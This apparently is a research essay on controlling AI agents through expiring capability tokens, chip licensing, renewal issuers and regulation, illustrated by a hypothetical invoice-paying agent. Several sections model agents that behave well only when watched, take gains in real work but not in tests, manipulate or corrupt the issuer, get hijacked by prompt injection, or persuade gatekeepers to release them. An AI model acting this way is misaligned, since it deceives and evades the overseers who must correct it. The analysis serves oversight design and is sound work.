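Petrie estimated in 2024 that a first firmware version might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, and that the firmware could be in use on real chips within a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says that metering on the chip, which any licence of this kind needs, still requires research and development. He cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would then take four more years to spread widely enough.

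The two accounts partly agree about current chips. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product literature that the H100 can verify its firmware and block old versions. The chip also has counters that record operations, data transfers and power use. But Ansari points out that firmware can access these counters, and that engineers built them to find faults, not to withstand tampering. He considers them the cheapest basis for licensing and the weakest against a hostile owner. Cooperative companies could soon use them under domestic rules. For greater assurance, he looks to a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

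O'Gara and colleagues cite an existing commercial example, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that a large manufacturer can run such a system. But defeating a limit on AI training may bring a military advantage, so attackers will invest more in doing so than a customer would to get a few processor features without paying.

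### Legislation and the industry's position

American lawmakers have moved towards tracking chips and away from switching them off. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, an earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have had the Commerce Department assess mechanisms that verify a chip's work, reduce its performance or disable it with a kill switch.

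The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 is narrower. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. Regular audits at the customer's site could count. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. The Act would not create a licensing scheme, though this wording doesn't forbid one.

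In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill included the Act and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the final defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

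Even this has divided the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act in March, objecting to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). Other companies supported it in a letter to congressional leaders, arguing that better verification would lead to faster export approvals and larger sales (NBC News, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

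Nvidia objects to off-switches more broadly. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and warns against controls that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported in 2025 that the company called such features a "gift to hackers". Nvidia had a commercial reason to speak out, because Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in a chip made for sale in China.

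The security argument partly applies to offline licensing. Petrie's designs have no remote "off" command for a hacker to send, but an attacker could still stop the chips by interrupting the supply of licences. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Customers abroad would also have to trust whichever government or company issued the licences. Telling them about the mechanism in advance would answer the complaint about secrecy, but they would depend on the issuer just as much.

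Nvidia has introduced monitoring software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can locate its chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that customers could choose whether to install it and that it can't disable a chip. In December 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. By then it covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance. The software could supply evidence for refusing a licence, though for now a chip that disappears from the system keeps working.

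### What a chip licence can and cannot stop

A chip licence would still work in some cases where a token fails, such as when an operator removes the gateway, a thief steals a whole data centre, or a model finds a permanent password to the payment service. In each case the chips would stop computing when their allowance ran out, whatever credentials the model held.

The meter can't distinguish one computation from another. For example, the invoice agent uses about as many clock cycles to pay a thief as to pay a supplier. Petrie expected his firmware to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it wouldn't have to detect what a chip was working on. But this also means that refusing to renew a licence stops everything on the chip, including other customers' work and perhaps the program that monitors the invoice agent for fraud.

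Chips without the mechanism would be unaffected. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that data-centre chips already in circulation will remain in use for a long transition period, even if every new chip includes controls. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip required a licence from a certain date, the share of computing power outside the scheme after t months would be about 2^(−t/10), ignoring chips that wear out. It would fall to half after ten months, 19% after two years and 4% after four.

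Although the old chips' share would shrink, they could still do as much work as before, and running an agent takes far less computing power than training its model. If a regulator refused licences to the data centre that runs the invoice agent, the company could keep running the agent on older chips. The agent's payment token would work there too, unless its issuer also refused to renew it.

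## How an AI system may respond to authority it can lose

If the issuer refuses to renew the invoice agent's token at 11:00, the gateway blocks every payment the agent attempts afterwards. This effect, called incapacitation, is the same whether the agent is pursuing a plan of its own, following instructions in a thief's email or making mistakes. The prospect of refusal might also change how the agent behaves before 11:00. This second effect, called deterrence, works only if the agent values future authority, meaning that its choices now depend on what it expects to be able to do later.

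Withholding a token stops an agent only after someone has noticed its misconduct, whereas the threat of withholding it could deter the first theft. But deterrence depends on the agent's goals, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent those goals are, or whether they are coherent at all. An agent that treats each invoice as a fresh task and doesn't care about the next one would not be deterred by the prospect of losing its token at 11:00.

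Deterrence also does little against prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions in an email loses nothing when the agent loses its token, and the hijacked agent is acting for the attacker. The threat of being refused a token therefore matters mainly for an agent that has its own aims and plans ahead.

### Tokens that an AI system wants for themselves

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a token designed purely for deterrence. Developers would build an AI system whose final goal is to receive "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences generated before the system existed. They would hand over the tokens at a steady rate while the system cooperated, and destroy the rest if it tried to seize them. The system couldn't achieve this goal by altering its own beliefs, because the goal would be to have the tokens, not to believe that it had them.

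Bostrom credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman in an endnote, but doesn't cite a publication. Dronic (2017), in *A path to AI*, also credits Shulman, but quotes Bostrom's wording. Bostrom's book therefore appears to be the original published statement of the token scheme, although the reasoning behind it is older. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compared what an AI system could expect from cooperation and from aggression, and suggested building systems whose demands people could easily satisfy. Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* presents joint work that she calls mostly Shulman's. She describes a boxed AI system choosing between an attempted escape and a promised reward, but doesn't mention cryptographic tokens.

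In Bostrom's version, the first token provides 99% of all the value the system could ever get, the second provides 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, defecting carries at least a 2% risk, and a system that loses one token gets no more. If the greatest possible value is 1, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone. Defection is worth at most 0.98, even if the system gets everything it wants whenever it escapes punishment. The system therefore cooperates, and the same comparison applies after each token.

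This works only if the system trusts its operators almost completely. Bostrom notes that the system might expect them to change their minds, raise the standard or fail to recognise good work. The five imperfect renewal conditions described earlier would wrongly refuse about 2.5% of compliant requests, which already exceeds his 1% limit.

A capability token has value to an agent only because of what it permits, so the two kinds of token fail in different ways.

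| | Capability token | Reward token |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld from an agent that doesn't care about it | The gateway still blocks the action | Nothing changes |
| The agent finds another way to act | The token loses most of its value | The token keeps its value |
| What a rebellious agent would attack | The gateway, the issuer or the route around them | The stored numbers and the people guarding them |

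Dronic proposes a mixture of the two, in which tokens unlock encrypted data that the system needs in order to operate. The system could rent the keys, steal them or break the encryption. Dronic expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find a way to break it, and so would spread the data over millions of separately encrypted stores. This defence depends on the stores' owners noticing an attack in time to restore an earlier, safe version of the system.

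Giving a system a desire for tokens doesn't remove its other desires. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) raises this objection to paying AI systems in "points" that people control. A system that cares about points might also care about making paperclips, which could still give it a reason to rebel. The paper therefore recommends paying in real resources, such as money or computing time, which are useful for almost any goal.

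### When compliance pays

A simple model shows how strong deterrence has to be. Suppose authority is worth v to an agent in each period, such as one token lifetime, and the agent gives the next period a weight of δ relative to the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps its authority indefinitely, its future authority is worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

The agent now gets an opportunity to gain g by misusing its token once. With probability p, the issuer detects the misuse and never renews the token again. The expected loss is p times the value of future authority, so compliance pays if

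g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and v = 1, future authority is worth 9, and the limit is 4.5. The agent would pass up a gain worth four periods of authority but take a gain worth five. The limit is sensitive to each assumption.

| Change to the example | Largest gain the agent would pass up |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The chance of detection falls to 5% | 0.45 |
| The agent can get 80% of the value without a token | 0.9 |
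| The company will replace the agent after five more periods | 1.8 |
| The company will replace the agent after one more period | 0.45 |
| The current period is the last | 0 |

An agent with a spare password to the payment service has less to lose. The issuer may also be less likely to detect misuse that needs no token. A temporary suspension is also weaker than permanent refusal. Refusing renewal for five periods gives the same limit, 1.8, as replacing the agent after five periods.

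A known replacement date removes deterrence in the last periods before it. An agent that could gain 3 by misusing its token in any period would comply if it expected to continue indefinitely, because 3 is below the limit of 4.5. With a fixed end date, working backwards from the last period shows that the agent would comply until four periods remained, then misuse its token in each of them for as long as it still had the token. The company could keep the date secret. If the agent expected a 10% chance of replacement after every period, the effective weight on the next period would fall to 0.81 and the limit to 2.1, but the agent would never know that it was in its final period and had nothing to lose.

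The company also has to decide which agent loses its authority. *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes copies of a model that care only about their own resources from copies that care equally about resources going to any copy. If a hundred copies of the invoice agent share a goal, cancelling one copy's token does little to hinder that goal, since another copy can take over its work. To deter them, the company would then have to stop all of them, including copies that had done nothing wrong.

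### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

While the threat holds, an agent that complies only because of it behaves just like one that would comply anyway. Its clean record raises its trust score and makes the issuer more willing to renew its token. But the record is evidence of how the agent behaves at the current values of p, δ and v, and any of these can change.

This matters most if the agent can recognise a test. Suppose it is certain that the company would detect misuse during an evaluation, but thinks the chance of detection in real work is 10%. With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the largest gain it would refuse is 9 in an evaluation and 0.9 in real work. It would therefore refuse a gain of 3 in every evaluation and take it in real work. Harder evaluations would reveal the difference only if they were also harder to recognise.

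The company can benefit from the agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a system still in training would probably recognise that any apparent opportunity to take control might be a test. If the agent can't tell tests from real work, it has to use the same estimate of p for both. The company could insert occasional false invoices into the agent's ordinary work and audit randomly selected payments in depth, so that any payment might be closely inspected.

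### Impatient systems and very large gains

Salamon considers making an AI system care so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape that would take several seconds. In the repeated model, this means lowering δ, which makes slow plans less attractive but quick thefts more attractive.

| Weight on the next period | Limit if the gain is immediate | Limit if the gain arrives ten periods later |
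|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 512 |

An impatient agent would reject almost any slow plan that put its next token at risk, but it would commit a quick theft for a very small gain. Impatience therefore suits a system whose dangerous actions all take time. It would make the invoice agent more dangerous, because a fraudulent payment takes less than a second. Salamon adds that the system might tamper with whatever clock its developers used to define "the next second".

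If the possible gain is control over a large part of the world, almost no stream of future authority can match it for a system that values each additional resource equally. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that a system with a 50% chance of taking over everything would require a sure payment of more than half of everything to cooperate. It proposes training systems to value additional resources less and less, according to

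u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. This value never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of taking over everything is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperation is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about 394. Spread out over time, that is about ten cents a day.

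The result depends heavily on whether the training works. Developers can't safely test whether a system that is cautious about small bets would stay cautious if it had a real opportunity to take control. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites early experiments with language models in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to very high stakes. Developers also need to choose the function carefully, because a system that is too cautious would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn more with a lower probability.

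Authority is a riskier reward than a small wage. An issuer might reward the invoice agent for a good month by raising its limit from €5,000 to €50,000 per payment. That increases v, which strengthens deterrence, but it also increases g, because the agent can now steal ten times as much in a single payment.

Even a cautious system has no reason to cooperate if it is more confident of a successful rebellion than of keeping its reward. Salamon describes a middle range of power in which bargains are possible, where the system is strong enough that people need a bargain but not so strong that it can do without one. The post *Making deals with early schemers* also focuses on early systems that have little chance of taking over on their own, and notes that a system will want more in return for cooperating if it doubts that people will honour the deal.

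### When a system has reason to accept a refusal

Deterrence assumes that the agent and the company want different things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) instead considers a robot that wants what its human operator wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A decision to switch it off gives the robot useful information, because the human may know that the action would do harm.

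Suppose the invoice agent has this goal and is considering an unusual payment. It estimates a 90% chance that paying would benefit the company by 10 units and a 10% chance that paying would harm it by 20 units.

- Paying immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking an accountant who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the accountant would stop the bad payment.

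If the accountant makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 11e, which is better than paying immediately only if e is below about 18%. An agent that is 99% sure the payment is good would ask only if the accountant's error rate were below about 2%. The agent therefore becomes less willing to accept refusal as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

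When an accountant examines a payment and refuses it, the refusal is evidence that the payment is bad, but a refusal caused by a crash of the token issuer's server is almost no evidence about the payment. After a crash, an agent that wants to help the company would therefore have more reason to look for another way to make the payment, perhaps to prevent a late fee. The gateway has to block the payment after either kind of refusal.

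The argument also requires the agent to share the company's goal. An agent that wants something else learns nothing useful about its own goal from a refusal.

### When a system has reason to influence the issuer

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it stops cooperating. He argues that the threat doesn't prevent misbehaviour, because the system can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. In a token scheme, the issuer is in that person's position.

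In the basic example of the repeated model, an agent that has just misused its token expects to lose 4.5, so it would give up as much as 4.5 for this influence if it made detection impossible. The value of future authority that deters the agent from misuse also gives it an equally strong reason to corrupt the issuer. An agent that never misuses its token can have the same motive if it fears being refused by mistake.

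The invoice agent could try to keep its authority without stealing a signing key. It could leave doubtful invoices until after the next review, write reassuring explanations for the accountant who checks exceptions, or schedule the wages for just after renewal so that refusing to renew would delay them. Each action might fall within its existing permissions.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. At a minimum, it should tolerate correction and not manipulate or deceive its developers. It should also keep its safety mechanisms working, or at least report when they break, and make sure any new systems it creates are corrigible too.

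Developers could reduce a system's motive to interfere with shutdown by adjusting its goals so that it expects the same value whether or not someone presses the off-switch. The invoice agent would then value a refused renewal as much as a granted one. It would have no reason to mislead the issuer, but it would also have no reason to report that the refusal mechanism had stopped working or to build the mechanism into a helper. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements.

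Indifference would also remove deterrence, since an agent that doesn't mind losing its token won't behave well to keep it. A company that built such an agent would have to rely on incapacitation and on the agent's other goals being good.

### Whether chokepoints hold against very capable systems

A chokepoint is a step that a system can't complete without outside authorisation, such as a renewal that needs two people's approval. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that such steps constrain even a superintelligent system, which can use its intelligence to choose what to try but must still wait for experiments and approvals.

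Luuk tested this in a simulation in which an agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

A superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1, since each test takes both agents the same time. In the digital version of the simulation, it was 8.6 times as fast without chokepoints and 2.8 times as fast when ten of the hundred steps required a slow authorisation. Compared with an agent that chose almost entirely at random, its speed advantage fell from a factor of 77 to 18 in the digital version and from 82 to 43 in a version with slow physical experiments.

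These reductions come largely from adding a similar delay to a short time and a long one. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 86, the first is 8.6 times as fast. If both must also wait 32 days for approvals, they need 42 and 118 days, and the ratio falls to 2.8. The more capable agent is still faster, but the wait increases its total time by a larger proportion.

The simulation treats every chokepoint as a delay, after which the agent gets permission. Its guards cannot refuse, make mistakes or be persuaded, so the results show how much time a working chokepoint takes, but not whether a capable system could talk its way past one.

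Bostrom argues that people are not secure systems, and reports an informal experiment in which a person played an AI system trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeeper agreed in three of five games, each a two-hour text conversation. Five games between people can't establish how often an AI system would succeed, but they show that a gatekeeper who firmly intends to refuse can still be persuaded.

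Luuk answers that persuading one person shouldn't be enough. A well-designed organisation separates duties, records each decision, and confirms important approvals through another channel or a hardware key. How much this helps depends on whether the guards judge independently and what happens after a failed attempt. If an agent needs three approvals and has an independent 60% chance of persuading each guard, it succeeds in 22% of attempts, but over ten separate attempts it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. At 10% per guard, the figures are 0.1% and 1%. If the guards report the first failed attempt and the issuer withdraws the agent's authority, the agent can't try again.

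If all three guards rely on the agent's own summary, they aren't independent, because one convincing false summary could get all three approvals. Each guard would need separate evidence.

Luuk accepts that controls would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw leading to critical authority and a superintelligent system could always find it. But an attacker also has to get the information and access needed to exploit the flaw before anyone responds. Whether it can depends on the particular system. Luuk considers the protection weakest where everything is digital, as with automated money transfers, because an agent may act before anyone can intervene. Requiring a physical key or a second person's approval would slow the agent down.

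On this evidence, chokepoints are worth having against systems that can't reliably persuade several well-informed people, but nobody has shown that they would work against more persuasive systems. Chokepoints can also fail without any persuasion. Luuk notes that companies have commercial reasons to give agents broad powers and to weaken approval steps that cause delays.

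## Who controls renewal and whether they will refuse it

An agent loses its authority at expiry only if the issuer is willing to refuse renewal. The company that runs the invoice agent could issue the tokens itself or let an outside party decide whether to renew them. Each possible issuer sees different evidence and faces different consequences for refusing.

| Issuer | What it knows | What refusal costs it | Who can overrule it |
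|---|---|---|---|
| The company operating the agent | Its own payments, logs and complaints, but little about the model | Its own work stops | Its managers, a regulator or a court |
| The model's developer | The model and its faults at other customers, but little about this company's suppliers | Sales, and perhaps the customer | Its managers, a regulator or a court |
| An insurer | Claims from many companies, and whatever the policy obliges them to report | Premiums | The company, by changing insurer, or a court |
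| An independent auditor | What it examines, usually at intervals | Fees | The company, by changing auditor, or the authority that accredits auditors |
| A regulator | What companies must report and what inspectors find | Political pressure, but no revenue | Courts and the government |
| An international body | What member states let it inspect | Disputes with those states | The states, by ignoring it or leaving |

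A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a serious fault in the invoice agent would cost €2 million, and the issuer thinks the chance of such a fault is q. If the issuer would bear a share s of the loss, and refusing renewal would cost it R, it gains by refusing when

q × s × €2 million > R

Suppose the insurer would pay 75% of the loss, the company 20% and the auditor 5%. Stopping the agent for a week costs the company €15,000 in extra work and late fees. The auditor and the insurer each expect to lose €10,000 in future business if they refuse renewal.

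| Issuer | Refuses when the chance of a serious fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.7% |
| Company | 3.75% |
| Auditor | 10% |

Without insurance, the company would bear the whole loss and would refuse at 0.75%. Insurance makes it more tolerant of risk, which gives the insurer one reason to want a say in renewal. The auditor is the most tolerant of the three, because it depends on the company's fees and would bear little of the loss. Legal liability or the threat of losing its accreditation would make it stricter.

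An insurer also needs to know which risks it can't price. In Chen's insurance-style scheme, the runtime hands a person any action that binds an outsider, such as filing a legal document. Chen argues that no reserve can put a price on undoing someone else's obligation. The contract also fixes the line between small and large payments, so a customer can't get large refunds treated as small ones by holding a bigger reserve. Chen tested this with a program acting as the underwriter, whereas a real insurer would also have to worry about losing the customer.

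An international body would cover the most people but have the least power over them. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as models for their proposed pause on large training runs. They treat setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance as separate tasks, and argue that enforcement without verification invites secret evasion. A state that kept inspectors out could therefore leave the body with no basis for refusing renewal.

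### Certificates under the EU AI Act

In some cases, the EU AI Act gives the renewal decision to notified bodies, which are independent organisations that a member state has designated to check high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, which gives the text as it stood in May 2026, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for systems covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and at most four years for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The notified body can extend a certificate only after reassessing the system.

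If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The response must be proportionate, the body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal.

A four-year certificate lasts as long as 35,064 consecutive hourly tokens. If a system stopped complying at a random moment and nobody acted before the certificate expired, it would keep its certificate for two more years on average. Expiry therefore does little to limit how long a noncompliant system stays certified. The scheme relies on suspension, which requires the notified body to find out that something has changed.

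The Act also covers assessors that fail. When a national authority suspends or withdraws a notified body's designation, it must report within three months on how this affects the certificates the body has issued, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can also require the body to suspend or withdraw certificates. If the member state doesn't act against an unfit body, the Commission can remove the designation itself, according to an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A token scheme needs a similar rule, because a gateway will keep accepting a discredited auditor's signature until someone removes the auditor's key.

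Assessors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to be lenient. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, partly addresses this for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but a lenient assessor can no longer count on the provider to hire it again.

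Few AI agents will need such a certificate. For the uses in Annex III, the July regulation's list of categories for notified bodies covers only biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, so it doesn't include an agent that pays invoices.

There is also little practice to learn from yet. Article 44 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed the requirements that a certificate covers. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A four-year certificate issued on the earlier date would run until December 2031. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national assessment arrangements arriving late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

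### California's suspension of Cruise

California has gone further and withdrawn permission from a working AI system. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her and stopped briefly. The Cruise software wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the vehicle drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

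The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Most of what is known about the three weeks before that comes from an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but those who met the DMV didn't mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, let the video "speak for itself", and answer whatever the officials asked. The internet connection was poor, and the video may have frozen or gone blank at the crucial moment. The DMV officials left without realising that the car had moved again.

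City officials saw the same video on the same day without technical trouble. One asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and the officials had Cruise replay the video up to six times. Another asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

A permit that expired daily would not have helped on 3 October. The DMV would have based its decision on the evidence it had, which left out the most important fact, and might well have renewed the permit. Short lifetimes give an issuer more chances to refuse, but each decision still depends on what the permit holder discloses.

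The department treated the omission as a separate reason for suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Two concern the danger posed by the vehicles, one covers misrepresenting safety information, and one covers any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public. A token issuer could adopt the same rule and refuse renewal when an operator conceals an incident, even if the incident alone would not have justified refusal. Without such a rule, an operator may do better by concealing an incident than by reporting it.

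The suspension took effect at once and had no set end. The DMV's conditions for lifting it included an analysis of the accident's cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why Cruise had not shared the complete incident data at the start. The DMV suspended the authority that the accident had called into question but left in place a narrower permit to test vehicles with a safety driver on board.

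Cruise's executives telephoned the DMV's director to try to delay the decision, and one of them wrote that a colleague was calling another official "to beg for 1 day" of discussion. The order arrived that morning anyway. The DMV earned nothing from Cruise's taxis, so it lost far less by refusing than the company did, which stopped its driverless service across the United States and later cut its workforce. A developer or operator deciding whether to suspend its own system would have had to impose those losses on itself.

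Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. Any audit can have similar gaps when the client decides what the auditor examines.

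The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission as having overlapping jurisdiction over the taxis, and notes that the city had asked the Commission to impose safety requirements before letting the service expand. Overlap gives the public a second chance to stop something dangerous, but it also lets a company tell different authorities different things, intentionally or not, as Cruise did on 3 October. Issuers who are jointly responsible for an agent should therefore share their evidence with each other.

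### India's "No Permission, No Take-off" rule

India tried to build the permission check into drones through its "No Permission, No Take-off" rule, which required a drone to have a signed permission before it could fly. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Unmanned Aircraft System Rules, 2021* (2021), published on 12 March, required every civil drone over 250 grams to be equipped with this check, enforced by tamper-proof hardware and firmware. As with chip licensing, the government would have controlled permission to use a device that stayed in its owner's hands.

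The government replaced these rules on 25 August, less than six months later. DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021) reports that start-ups, researchers and users had found the March rules restrictive because of the paperwork and the number of permissions. The new rules left the take-off check for the government to introduce later, with six months' notice to the industry. They also abolished several other approvals, including the certificate of manufacture and airworthiness. India's Press Information Bureau describes the new rules as based on trust and self-certification.

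The National Law Review reported that the August rules left no mandatory safety features in force at the time, though it expected the government to bring some back. Accounts of the change mention no forged permissions or other technical failures. The government dropped the requirement because it burdened the whole industry, including many people whose flights posed little danger.

An issuer of AI tokens could provoke the same reaction by requiring approval for everything. If the invoice agent needs a fresh approval to read a price list, staff will press for the removal of the whole system, including the check on payments. The system would be more likely to last if it reserved strict checks for actions that can do serious harm.

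### Powers and promises in 2026

The July regulation also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to stop AI systems. The Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system, and prohibit or restrict the system's sale or use on national markets. A provider that defies it faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

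These powers are compulsory, but they are slow compared with token renewal. The Office must send a provider its preliminary findings before it can formally find that the provider has broken the rules. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. An agent making five calls a second could make about 52 million calls in that time. The powers suit deciding whether a product should be on the market, but somebody else would have to decide whether to renew each hour's token.

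The regulation also lets a company offer commitments during an investigation, and the AI Office can then make them binding by a formal decision. If the company breaks them, the Office can fine it and reopen the case. The Office can also reopen the case if the company's information was incomplete or misleading, which is the problem California had with Cruise.

A developer's own promise to pause is much weaker. Nobody outside the company can enforce it unless a law or contract gives them that right, and the developer can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive, which is also when it matters most. The promise may still influence employees and customers, but an issuer shouldn't count it as a condition that someone else will enforce.

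Courts may give developers a stronger reason to refuse renewal. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, developers would have to weigh their liability against what they would lose by stopping a system, which means a larger s in the earlier formula.

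Officials have been more willing to refuse one company than to impose a check on every company. California acted against Cruise after a visible injury, when it had a clear legal basis and only one company to confront. India and the EU both postponed their requirements, which would have applied to many companies that had done nothing wrong. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but conditional renewal for AI agents would face the same difficulty, because every operator would pay for the checks and nobody would see the accidents they prevented.

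### Operators that can't do without the agent

Refusal also becomes harder as the operator depends more on the agent. In the earlier calculation, a week without the invoice agent cost the company €15,000, and the company would refuse renewal if the chance of a serious fault exceeded 3.75%. Suppose the company then dismisses most of its accounts staff, so a week without the agent would cost €60,000. It would now refuse only if the chance exceeded 15%, four times the earlier threshold, even though the agent is no safer than before.

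An outside issuer faces this pressure too. If a hospital or a power company can't operate without its agent, a regulator that refuses renewal will be blamed for the consequences. The operator can point this out during any dispute, and the agent benefits without having to do anything.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider this problem for electricity grids in *A-CPES* (2026). Licensed dispatchers now decide how to respond when, for example, no available plan meets all the grid's limits. Zhang and colleagues expect AI agents to take over much of this work, because the growth of wind and solar power creates more work than the available dispatchers can handle. They want the rules on authority written before this happens, and warn that once a grid relies on its agents, the rules will have to fit whatever the agents already do.

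The framework has levels of autonomy from A0, with no agent, to A5, where a supervised agent has the widest authority. To keep an agent at A4 or A5, the operator must regularly hold an "unplug-the-agent" drill, withdrawing the agent and measuring whether the staff on duty can take over its work in the time that the work normally allows. Grid operators already rehearse equipment failures in this way. The drill is needed because people lose skills they don't use, and staff could forget how to do the agent's work even while its performance record is perfect.

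The invoice company could run a similar drill by withholding the agent's token for a day. Suppose the agent normally pays 600 invoices a day and the three remaining staff can check and pay 50 each. They would fall behind by 450 invoices a day, or 4,500 during a two-week refusal. The company could survive this if no more than 150 payments a day were urgent and the staff could identify them. The drill would test both conditions. It might also reveal that nobody remembers how to log in to the payment service, or that the list of urgent payments exists only in the agent's memory.

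A drill on a quiet day with two weeks' notice would give too favourable a result, because managers would bring in extra people. Zhang and colleagues similarly want evidence from rare conditions before an agent is promoted to a higher level, because thousands of uneventful hours are weak evidence of how it would behave in an emergency. For the invoice agent, this would mean an unannounced drill at the end of the month, when wages are due.

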